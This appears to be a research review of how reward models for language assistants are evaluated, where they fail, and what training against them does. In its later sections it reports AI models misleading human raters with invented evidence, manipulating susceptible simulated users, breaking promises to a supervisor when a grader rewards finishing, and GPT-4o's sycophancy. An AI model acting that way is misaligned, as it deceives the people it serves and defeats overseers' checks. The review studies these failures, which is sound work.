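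Popularity also reflects only immediate approval. Arena voters tend to favour long answers and mark down appropriate refusals, so a reward model that scores answers the same way would do well on this test. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the votes for style, accuracy on human preferences predicted the results slightly less well, while accuracy on checkable questions predicted them as well as before.

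Ma and colleagues report that their personalised benchmark predicts output quality better than earlier personalised benchmarks do, under both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. But they judged those outputs by the same kind of user-specific criteria they used to build the benchmark, which probably accounts for some of the advantage.

### When a reward model contradicts its training labels

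A reward model can disagree with raters because the raters were wrong. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of a small reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source project. One was trained on the 160,800 response pairs in HH-RLHF, and the other had not seen them. In 26% of the pairs, the version trained on them still scored the response that raters had rejected higher.

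Revel and colleagues also had GPT-4 label each response as helpful or harmless. GPT-4 gave both responses the same label in 73% of pairs. The last column below covers the other 27%.

| Reward model's verdict before and after training | Share of pairs | How often GPT-4 sided with the raters |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with raters both times | 48% | 86% |
| Disagreed, then agreed | 26% | 74% |
| Agreed, then disagreed | 8% | 47% |
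| Disagreed both times | 18% | 34% |

GPT-4 disagreed with the raters in about two thirds of the pairs that the reward model never learned. The raters may have chosen badly in those pairs. Revel and colleagues also suggest that the two models may judge helpfulness similarly because they were pretrained on similar text, but they could not test this without access to that text. Bad labels probably explain much of the result, since even trained raters often disagree with each other, and a reward model that matched every label would have memorised the raters' mistakes.

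On average, training moved the scores in the intended direction. Revel and colleagues regressed the scores on 19 features labelled by GPT-4. Before training, a harmless response scored 0.85 points lower than a harmful one whose other features were the same. After training, it scored 2.09 points higher. The increase in score associated with eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81 points.

Tone still affected the reward model's choices. Revel and colleagues had a language model reword 1% of the pairs while keeping their meaning, and the reward model's agreement with the raters fell from 74% to 71%. When the rewording made the preferred response less positive in tone, the odds that the reward model switched to the wrong response were 13% higher. The effect is small, but rewording that keeps the meaning should not change which response the reward model prefers.

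### Right verdicts with unclear grounds

*Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a reward model reaching a correct verdict that could have several explanations. Someone asks what mitochondria do. Response A says in one sentence that they generate the cell's energy. Response B is long and wrongly says that they make proteins. The model, RM-Mistral-7B, scores A at 1.23 and B at −0.92.

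The reward model may have scored A higher because A is correct, because it is short, or because it contains the familiar phrase "powerhouses of the cell". A benchmark would count the ranking as correct whatever the reason.

### Changing one property at a time

A counterfactual edit directly tests an explanation of a reward model's scores by changing one property of a response and leaving the rest alone. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes several such edits with their scores. One uses the prompt "Why can cattle fly?" to test whether a small reward model from the Skywork series favours responses that answer directly before giving any context.

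| Original response | Edit | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describes cattle, then says confusingly that they have wings but are not naturally capable of flight | Adds a plain statement at the start that cattle cannot fly | 0.30 | 3.03 |
| Opens by saying that cattle cannot fly, then explains why | Moves that statement to the end of the explanation | 7.06 | 5.75 |

Both scores moved as predicted, but the second edit is better evidence. The first edit gave a muddled response a clear, correct answer, so the 2.7-point gain could be a reward for correctness. The second kept the correct answer and mainly changed its position, which lowered the score by 1.3 points. On the Bradley-Terry scale, that gap corresponds to a predicted 79% of raters choosing the direct version.

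Editing a response to change one property usually changes others too. When a language model makes a response longer, it may also fix the grammar or add facts. A method called RATE reduces this problem by having the language model rewrite the response twice, first to add the property being tested and then to remove it from that rewrite. Researchers compare the two rewrites instead of using the original, so that any other changes the language model tends to make when rewriting appear in both.

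### Showing the same edited pairs to people

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used RATE to test five properties: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They made 100 pairs for each property, collected three human verdicts on each pair, and compared the majority verdict with those of four reward models, all trained on the same large collection of preference data.

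On average, a reward model disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. Disagreement was above 50% for jargon and vagueness, which the reward models favoured much more often than people did. It was lowest for lists, at 12.6%. The reward models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but people usually chose it too, so here the models seem to have learned a real human preference.

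Reward models can choose responses with a given property about as often as people do and still disagree with people on many individual pairs, as the sycophancy results show. People chose the flattering version about half the time, and reward models chose it somewhat less often. But the reward models disagreed with people on 40.6% of the pairs, not far from the 50% expected if both had chosen at random. Three commercial language models acting as judges were further from the human rate, choosing the flattering version roughly 75–85% of the time.

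Some of the disagreement must come from the small panels. If 70% of people prefer one version of a pair, most members of a three-person panel will prefer the other version 22% of the time. A reward model that always predicted the majority's preference would therefore still disagree with the panel on 22% of such pairs. The paper doesn't estimate how often a second panel would have disagreed with the first. The small panel size matters most for sycophancy, where opinion was divided, and least for lists.

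The edits also vary in quality. In the paper's sample pair for length, the short response says that exercise helps the heart and muscles and reduces stress. The long one is wordier, but it also recommends 30 minutes a day and mentions the stress hormone cortisol. A reward model that scored the long one higher could be responding to the extra information or the jargon rather than the length.

Bharadwaj and colleagues traced some of these preferences to the training data. When only one response in a training pair used a list, raters had chosen that response 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. On the edited pairs, having more of a property correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. The paper describes the properties as nearly three times more predictive of the model's choices, but the change of sign is more striking because it means that people,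 on average, slightly disliked the properties that reward models tended to score higher.

They then retrained the reward models on new pairs. They kept the response raters had preferred and rewrote the rejected one to add a feature such as jargon, so that jargon appeared only in losing responses. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Scores on RewardBench hardly changed.

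Both failures occurred because the new pairs teach a reward model that a property is bad, when developers usually want it to ignore the property or reward it only where people would. People liked the lists, so penalizing lists moved the reward models away from people's preferences. To train a reward model to ignore jargon, a developer would also need pairs in which the better response contains it.

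### Which biases persist

Fein and colleagues found this kind of overcorrection in newer reward models. They took correct solutions to school math problems, had a language model make them more verbose, and compared both versions with an incorrect solution of normal length. An older reward model, based on the small language model DeBERTa, gave verbose answers higher scores. Several newer ones, whose developers had selected training data to remove that bias, gave them lower scores. These newer models sometimes scored a concise wrong solution above a verbose correct one.

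All five reward models also gave lower scores to answers that expressed doubt. When Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers, the models' accuracy at picking them over wrong ones fell by 22.6% on average. The models scored a confident wrong answer above the same answer with the doubt added. The order in which a response listed the options also affected scores.

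To test for sycophancy, the researchers used only questions on which a reward model scored the correct answer highest. They then added a suggestion from the user and checked whether the reward model's top choice matched it.

| Reward model | Matched the user's wrong suggestion | Matched the user's correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| Allen AI, built on Llama 8B | 58% | 99.6% |
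| Skywork, built on Qwen 0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork, built on Llama 8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork, built on Qwen 8B | 24% | 96% |

The Skywork model built on Llama 8B led the RewardBench 2 ranking at the time, but a user's mistake could change its verdict in 31% of the cases it had judged correctly. The DeBERTa result is harder to explain by sycophancy alone, because that model switched away from 40% of its correct answers when the user suggested those same answers. Almost any change to the prompt may have changed its scores.

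### Removing a bias from inside the model

Fein and colleagues tried to correct these biases without retraining. Before a reward model outputs a score, it represents the whole response as a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. The researchers averaged these points for responses with a property, such as hedging, and for matching responses without it. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, p, which they scaled to length 1. They then removed that direction from the representation h of every new response:

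corrected h = h − (p · h) p.

If h were (3, 4) and the direction were (1, 0), the corrected h would be (0, 4). The reward model's last layer calculates the score as a weighted sum of these numbers, so the removed direction no longer contributes to the score.

This reduced the biases about length and doubt, and the effect of answer order in three of the models. In a test of best-of-64 sampling on math problems, the average correlation between score and length among answers to the same question fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and the share of correct answers rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by at most 0.8 points, but the paper formally establishes only that the loss is less than 5 points, which is the gap between the first and fifth models in the ranking.

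The method failed for sycophancy because removing the direction for agreement with the user also made the reward models worse at rewarding agreement with users who were right. This makes sense because users are often right, so agreement with them is a useful sign of a correct answer. A correction would have to depend on whether the user is right, which no single direction seems to capture.

### Model styles and inherited preferences

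Preference data often contain text from well-known language models, so a reward model may learn to favour a particular model's style. Fein and colleagues measured how probable each of 4,800 responses was under ten language models. They subtracted the median value for the other nine models from each model's value to measure how typical the response was of that model in particular. They calculated the rank correlation between this measure and the reward.

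The correlation between model style and reward rank had an average size of about 0.1 for each of the five reward models. Squaring this gives the share of the variation in reward ranks associated with style, roughly 1%. For some language models, the correlations were between 0.2 and 0.4 in size, or 4–16% of the variation. Some styles were associated with higher rewards and others with lower ones.

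These figures don't show that style caused the scores. Some language models write better answers than others, so a reward model that responded only to quality would also give higher scores to text typical of the better models. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that style and content are entangled here. A counterfactual test would have one language model restate another's answer in its own style, with the same content, and then compare the reward model's scores for the two versions.

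A reward model might also inherit preferences from the language model it was built on. According to Fein and colleagues, RewardBench 2 found that reward models rank text from their own base model's family slightly higher on average. The sycophancy table also hints at inherited preferences. The two larger Skywork models are the same size and had the same reward training, but the one built on Llama gave in to wrong suggestions 31% of the time, compared with 24% for the one built on Qwen. Their scores also differed in how well they matched expressed confidence to correctness, with correlations of 0.35 for Llama and 0.18 for Qwen.

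If this difference does come from the base models, part of what a reward model rewards doesn't come from the raters' verdicts. Collecting better verdicts might not remove that part, especially on questions that the preference data rarely cover. One comparison between two base models can't establish how common this is, and neither result shows whether reward models inherit broader moral or political values.

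### Information a model has and information it uses

Huo and colleagues' benchmark, MRMBench, tests whether a reward model's internal representation of a response contains information about six qualities: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For each quality, they froze the reward model and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict human labels from that representation.

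No reward model came near the top on all six. On an easy version with two labels per quality, the best reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B averaged 79.6%, compared with 75.2% for a baseline built on the same language model. On a harder version with three labels, the best model's average fell to 67.0%.

Some of the high scores may mean little. Five reward models scored exactly 90.9% on complexity in the easy version, which would happen if their probes had all learned to give the more common label for every response.

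To test whether the probes predict training results, Huo and colleagues trained ten reward models and used each to train an assistant by reinforcement learning. Probe accuracy correlated at above 0.8 with the assistants' win rates on each quality. But the reward models differed only in their base model and amount of preference data, which ranged from 50,000 to 400,000 pairs. More data could raise both probe accuracy and win rates without either causing the other.

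A successful probe also doesn't show that the information affects the score. A reward model could represent correctness accurately while its last layer gave correctness no weight. Huo and colleagues measure how close a response's representation is to typical examples of each quality. They take closeness as a sign that the reward relies on that quality, but it only measures what the representation resembles.

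When the researchers dropped responses that were far from all the typical examples during training, the assistant's win rate rose from 57.3% to 62.5%. Dropping the same number at random lowered it to 54.3%. Distance may therefore help identify responses unlike the ones the reward model can judge, whether or not it shows what the score is based on.

### Explanations that predict a change in score

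Most edit tests cover only properties that researchers thought of in advance. RewardExplainer, the system that produced the cattle example, trains a language model to propose the explanations too. It works in four steps:

1. The explainer reads two responses and the reward model's ranking of them, and proposes several specific reasons for the ranking.
2. A second language model adds the proposed property to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one.
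3. The reward model scores both edited responses. An explanation passes if the first score rises and the second falls.
4. Direct preference optimization trains the explainer to produce explanations like those that passed.

He and colleagues tested it on 300 new pairs for each of three reward models, with three explanations per pair. The table shows how many explanations passed in both directions.

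| Reward model | Earlier method with a fixed list of properties | GPT-4o | RewardExplainer, best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 21% | 36% | 48% |
| Skywork, built on Qwen 1.7B | 23% | 35% | 41% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 19% | 38% | 45% |

Training on the reward model's own scores clearly helped, but more than half of the explanations still failed. If edits moved scores up or down at random, about a quarter of explanations would pass in both directions, so this result is moderately better than chance.

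One successful explanation suggests that the reward model RM-Mistral-7B rewards the appearance of step-by-step work even when the work is wrong. The model scored two wrong answers to 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, for which the correct answer is v = −1. It gave 4.8 to a step-by-step solution ending in v = 24 and 2.4 to a response that just said v = 4. Adding steps to the second response raised its score by 1.3 points, and removing the steps from the first lowered its score by 3.6.

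He and colleagues also used the explanations to find six suspected biases, including padding, polished language and repeating the user's details back to them. They added these features to rejected responses and retrained the reward models, much as Bharadwaj and colleagues had done. On RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to superficial tricks, RM-Mistral-7B rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. The same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the gain didn't depend on the explanations. The Skywork model gained about 1 point in total.

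Another of the six suspected biases is a preference for precise statements of uncertainty, such as a confidence of 80–90%. An invented figure deserves a lower score, but a justified one makes an answer more honest. If such statements appear only in the losing responses in the training data, a reward model may learn to penalise justified figures as well as invented ones. Fein and colleagues found that current models already penalise expressions of uncertainty too much.

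The main weakness of RewardExplainer is that it relies on language models for nearly every step. In the final tests, GPT-5-mini made the edits and graded the quality of the explanations. It and another OpenAI model also rated how cleanly the edits were made, with averages above 9 out of 10. Despite these ratings, some edits may have changed more than intended. In one example, a response says that a MacBook has four legs. Adding a clarification "to avoid misunderstanding" raised the response's score by 5.6 points, while removing the clarification from a correct response lowered the score by only 0.3. The added clarification may also have corrected the mistake, which could explain the difference.

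Training could make this problem worse. The explainer learns from the explanations that pass, and a vague one such as "clarifies the context" gives the editor more freedom to improve an answer than "uses bullet points" does. People could check a random sample of edits to see how often the editor makes unintended changes.

### Matching experiments on people

All of these tests measure what the reward model responds to. If its score falls when an answer loses its confident tone, then tone affects the score, but this doesn't show whether tone affected the raters. The reward model could have learned to use tone as a proxy or inherited the preference from its base model. OpenAI's audit of a reward it used to shape an assistant's personality has the same limit.

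When an answer is plainly right or wrong, researchers can often test a reward model without human verdicts. They don't need raters to establish that it shouldn't favour v = 24, for example. But there is no answer key for how much sympathy a worried patient should get, or whether a list helps, so people have to judge the same edited pairs as the reward model. Of the studies above, only Bharadwaj and colleagues did this, with 100 pairs per property and one round of verdicts.

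Suppose researchers took a correct answer about ibuprofen and lisinopril and made only its tone more hesitant. If the reward model's score fell but raters were as happy with the hesitant version, the reward model would be responding to a difference that didn't matter to the raters. If raters also liked the hesitant version less, the reward model would have learned one of their actual reasons for preferring an answer. The researchers could then show the raters a pharmacist's note confirming that both versions were equally accurate, and ask them to choose again.

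## What happens when models are trained against a reward model

Researchers who edit answers can test only the properties they think of. Training, by contrast, reinforces any property that raises the reward model's score, including ones that no rater cared about and no researcher thought to test. It therefore tends to find answers whose scores don't reflect the raters' reasons for approval.

### The rise and fall of true reward

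To see how training against a reward model affects quality, researchers need to measure the quality of the outputs at each stage as well as their score. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues did this by asking people to judge summaries. As training went further, people at first liked the summaries more and then liked them less, although the reward model predicted steady improvement. But collecting enough human judgments to plot quality throughout training is expensive.

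In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a "gold" reward model, the six-billion-parameter one from the InstructGPT project. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of them. They then optimized only against a smaller model's score and treated the gold model's score as the true reward.

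They measured how far optimization had gone by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-n sampling, the gain in true reward followed

gain = d(a − b·d).

Here a sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and b sets how soon it starts to fall. Both depend on the smaller reward model's size and training data. If a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gain is 0.75 at d = 1, peaks at 1 when d = 2 (a KL divergence of 4), falls back to 0.75 at d = 3, and reaches zero at d = 4. By the usual formula for best-of-n drift, reaching the peak takes about 150 responses per prompt and losing the whole gain takes about 24 million, so the true reward would still be rising for a developer who samples a few dozen. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

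For reinforcement learning, the curve was

gain = d(a − b·log d).

With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the gain peaks at about 1.4 when d is 2.7 and falls to zero when d is 7.4. The values of a and b differ between the two methods, so these distances don't show which method is safer. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting model for the same improvement. When the researchers compared the methods at equal scores from the smaller reward model, the results looked more alike.

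Random error in the scores can't by itself explain the fall in quality. Suppose a score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. Outputs that score 2 points above average are then only 1 point better on average, but that is still an improvement. For quality to fall, the errors have to get worse as the policy moves away from the starting model. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps.

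More preference data and larger reward models both delayed the fall in true reward. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. Using four times as much data raised the true reward substantially, while going over the same data four times made no difference. A larger policy gained less from training, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller one's. This is mildly reassuring about more capable models, though the researchers tried only two policy sizes. They also warn that their curves may not hold for models able to manipulate a reward model deliberately.

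### Later work on the curves

Direct preference optimization has no separate reward model, but it has the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to models trained with such methods, using GPT-4's choices as a proxy for true quality. The formula had half the error of a curve based on the KL divergence and its square. A curve based on d and its square, the shape Gao and colleagues found for best-of-n, fit about as well as the formula. So the rise and fall in quality seems to be general, but it is less certain that the formula needs a logarithm.

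Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one by treating the true reward of each possible answer as a random draw from a bell curve. They prove that, however a developer uses the comparisons, the gain is at most

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

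where σ is the spread of true rewards, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. When K is the smaller quantity, the limit grows in proportion to d, which matches the early part of Gao and colleagues' curves. When the logarithm is smaller, the data set the limit and further optimization can't raise it. More data raise it slowly. With p at 0.1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by only about half.

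They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and three smaller reward models. The best true reward that best-of-n could reach grew roughly as the square root of log M. For the smallest reward model, this explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for log M and 80% for the square root of M. The first two fits are too close to tell apart. They used best-of-n and an idealised substitute for reinforcement learning, so they have yet to test the rule on a policy trained in the usual way or on human preferences.

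Their proof also suggests that limited data needn't make outputs worse. In the proof, the reward model scores each answer with the best estimate of its true reward that can be made from the comparisons, so an answer gets an average score if the comparisons provide no information about it. Optimizing against those scores eventually stops helping but does no harm on average. Real reward models do harm when they give a very high score to an answer that the comparisons provide no information about.

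### How much of the gain is length

A gold reward model can show that quality fell, but not which properties training exploited. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the improvement in score came from longer answers. They trained seven-billion-parameter Llama models on three preference datasets: human judgments of researched answers (WebGPT), upvotes on technical answers (Stack), and synthetic preferences between chatbot replies (RLCD). They sorted the outputs from before and after training into groups by length, each covering a 20-token range, and measured how much the score rose within each group. The rest of the gain came from more outputs falling into the groups for longer answers.

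They also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded outputs only for being close to a target length, such as 156 tokens. The win rates below are against the starting model, as judged by language models simulating raters.

| Dataset | Average tokens before and after standard training | Share of score gain within length groups | Win rate with the reward model | Win rate with the length formula |
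|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100, 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203, 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59, 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The 2% for WebGPT is uncertain because few outputs from before and after training were similar in length. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the figure was 15%. Either way, most of the gain on WebGPT, the only dataset with human raters, came from longer outputs.

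But length alone didn't explain the simulated raters' preferences. On WebGPT, the model trained with the length formula averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons. The longest of eight answers from the starting model averaged 141 tokens but won only 48%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty ruled out repetitive padding, so the model had to become more descriptive to reach the target length. The learned reward models therefore added little to what a crude formula could achieve, but some of the extra length may have been useful.

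The preference for length was also hard to remove. Penalizing length in the score made training fail on two of the three datasets. Balancing the WebGPT data to remove the advantage of longer answers eliminated the correlation between length and score, but it also reduced the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, length and score were still strongly correlated (0.62) after balancing.

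### Approval that rises without correctness

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out a second gap, between the raters' verdicts and what the raters want. Wen, Zhong and colleagues studied this gap in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using real people and tasks with known answers.

The researchers trained separate seven-billion-parameter models for two tasks. One was to choose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argue for the choice. The other was to write a program that passed a set of tests. For the question task, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. They didn't have enough human judgments to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. This imitated their raters,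 who usually wrote a couple of simple tests of their own.

Thirty-five raters, many of them teachers, writers or editors, then had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. Neither group knew whether an output came from before or after training, and both earned more for correct judgments. Reinforcement learning barely improved correctness in any of the three cases, but approval rose. The false positive rate below is the share of wrong outputs that raters judged correct, counting only questions the models got wrong both before and after training.

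| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

In the first row, raters ended up doing worse than chance. Their comments suggest this was because the trained model defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and with consistent but false arguments. The programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the common mistakes that people look for, but still failed on harder cases.

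Experts with more than three minutes to check a passage of that length would presumably have caught more errors. But the people whose judgments trained the first reward model had no time limit, and training on those judgments still made wrong answers more convincing. The programming result is weaker evidence about learned reward models, because the researchers chose a reward that ignored harder cases. It does show what can happen when a reward closely resembles the raters' own checks. The reward's correlation with a rater (0.59) was almost as high as the correlation between two raters (0.63).

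This approval isn't informed, since anyone who saw the answer key would withdraw it. Hindsight ratings could correct it only where the outcome exposes the error. Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's internal states. It had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did no better than chance on these unintended errors.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and colleagues (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate the users who rewarded manipulation, even when those users were a small minority, and behaved normally with the rest. A developer who checked a random sample of conversations could easily miss this. The behaviour is consistent with the incentive that Carroll and colleagues derived mathematically, although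 simulated users may be easier to influence than real ones.

### When removing one bias strengthens another

Developers who find that a reward model favours length usually try to remove that one preference. Lamparth and colleagues, whose length penalty made a small model overconfident and less accurate, call this kind of failure reward bias substitution. Their modified reward was

reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100).

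A three-billion-parameter Llama model was trained four times at each of three λ values: 0, 4 and 8. With λ at 8, an extra 25 tokens lowered the score by 2 points.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones (AUC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia | 56% | 41% |

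Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, and sycophancy didn't change measurably. The researchers' explanation is that hedging takes extra words, so a length penalty discourages it, and reward models already tend to penalize it.

However, accuracy fell much more than confidence rose, perhaps simply because shorter answers leave less room to work toward the right one. By the researchers' definition, a correction counts as bias substitution if another unwanted property changes and true quality fails to improve, even if the change didn't cause the lack of improvement. The experiment meets that definition, but it doesn't show that the policy became more confident because this recovered lost reward.

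Lamparth and colleagues also prove that ordinary benchmarks can't detect the problem. A benchmark tests a reward model on existing answers, but training produces new ones. The same corrected reward model, with the same benchmark results, can lead to a real improvement, a substituted bias or an overcorrection, depending only on the model from which training starts. For example, training can exploit a reward for confidence much more if the starting model's answers vary a lot in how confident they sound than if they all sound equally confident. The result holds even if the benchmark includes the true quality of every answer.

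They then retested a published correction for length. Across all prompts, it cut the average correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037. But on a test of general instructions, the four strongest reward models now tended to give shorter answers higher scores than longer answers to the same prompt. With one reward model, the correction lowered best-of-n accuracy on school math problems by 3.6 points.

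They recommend testing a correction on the outputs it produces, by using the corrected reward model for best-of-n sampling or a short training run. They also recommend using at least two different starting models and reporting changes in length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with enough evidence to rule out substitution. Even this test covers only the properties measured, so a bias could still move to an unmeasured one.

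### Models that act on what the grader rewards

A policy can also learn to give good answers for the wrong reason, even from a perfect reward model. Suppose one policy gives accurate advice about ibuprofen because training made it accurate, and another because it predicts that the grader (whatever scores its outputs) rewards accuracy. Both write the same answers, so they earn the same scores. Their answers would differ only if the second policy came to expect a different grader or none.

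*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, calls the second policy's tendency reward-seeking. Some models reason openly about graders. In one transcript, a user asks for an odd number, but stray data in the prompt describe a grader that rewards even numbers, and the model disregards the request. A model can also act on beliefs about graders without writing them down, so the researchers changed those beliefs and measured the effect on behaviour, much like a counterfactual edit.

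To do this, they trained models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company style guides. In one set, OpenAI's automatic code grader rewards a certain coding style and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite. In the other set, the preferences are swapped. One copy of the model learned from each set, and the measure was

gap = rate of the style when the grader wants it − rate when leadership wants it.

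Changing only the grader's preference would have given ambiguous results, because a model might infer that its developer or users wanted the same thing. The researchers tested the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified that party, but a model trained to please users still favored the grader on three of the four sets of tasks.

They then applied it to four stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. On harmless choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, the models increasingly followed the grader over leadership, users and an invented European law. The models' preferences among those other three changed little, which makes it less likely that later models were just better at absorbing the documents. The trend was clear on two of the four main coding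 tests and mixed on the others.

The researchers also created a conflict between honesty and finishing the task. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could then complete its work only by using it.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership wants honesty | Broke it when the preferences are swapped |
|---|---|---|
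| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it learned from any documents. So the documents didn't teach it to lie, but believing that the grader rewards honesty mostly stopped it from lying. A test on falsifying regulatory reports showed a similar pattern. The documents described situations much like these tests, so the size of the effect may not carry over to less familiar situations.

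These graders mainly checked code, and the models were unreleased intermediate versions, so this is only indirect evidence about assistants trained on human approval. But the reasoning applies to any grader. The usual way to fix a flawed proxy is to add more varied examples, which may not work here because a reward-seeking policy that correctly predicts the grader's scores will also score well on the new examples. A better reward model would improve how such a policy behaves under supervision, but it would not give the policy the raters' reasons for behaving that way.

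### Remedies

The easiest remedy for overoptimization is to stop training early. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early, and for a given KL divergence it didn't measurably improve the true reward. They caution that other training settings might change this result. Stiennon and colleagues' human ratings support stopping early, since people preferred summaries from moderately optimized models to those from heavily optimized ones. But a developer has to find the point where quality peaks, and human approval is a reliable guide only if raters can recognise good outputs. In Wen and colleagues' study, approval rose while correctness barely changed, so a developer watching approval would have seen no reason to stop.

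An ensemble combines several reward models, for example by using the lowest of their scores. If two models give a padded answer 2 points and a third gives it −1, the answer scores −1, so padding isn't rewarded. This protects against errors that differ between the models, but not against a preference for length that all of them learned from the same raters. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023, cited by Aouad and colleagues) concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. Tests of ensembles have usually used a stronger model as the judge, as Gao and colleagues did, instead of new human ratings.

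Causal data augmentation is meant to fix the reward model itself. Developers add training pairs in which they have changed a single property, so that the reward model can learn which properties matter and which only occur alongside them. Bharadwaj and colleagues used a simple version, retraining on edited pairs. They compared the reward model's choices between prepared answers with human judgments, and the results were mixed. Lamparth and colleagues' proof shows that success on such choices doesn't guarantee a better policy.

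Developers can also collect new human verdicts on the policy's latest outputs and retrain the reward model before continuing. If training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, each with a retrained reward model, Gao and colleagues' formula implies an extra gain of b·d·log k. With b at 0.5 and d at 4, four rounds would add about 2.8 points. They derived this result but did not test it, and it assumes that a and b stay the same in every round. Collecting new verdicts is supported by more human evidence than the other remedies. Bai and colleagues (2022) trained Anthropic's early assistants with new feedback about once a week, and crowdworkers rated the resulting models higher.

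That evidence is still the approval of people much like those who supplied the training data. New verdicts correct the reward model when the policy has found answers that raters dislike, but they reinforce the reward model's mistake when the policy has found wrong answers that raters believe. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that policies and evaluators can develop shared blind spots as they adapt to each other. A developer could guard against this by sending some outputs from every round to people with more time, expertise or access to the facts than the ordinary raters, and counting how often they overturn the ordinary raters' verdicts.

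## What deployed assistants have shown

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, using a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. The raters were ordinary users who brought their own problems to the model, and about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Cases like this show how approval works as a reward outside the laboratory, but they are much less controlled than experiments.

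### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

Before release, OpenAI's update generally did well on prepared test questions. People also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody specifically flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, although its Model Spec discourages it. The company decided that users' reactions outweighed the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

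The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem because it partly measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which the new reward had trained the model to improve. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would likely do well on that measure.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early use and feedback had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

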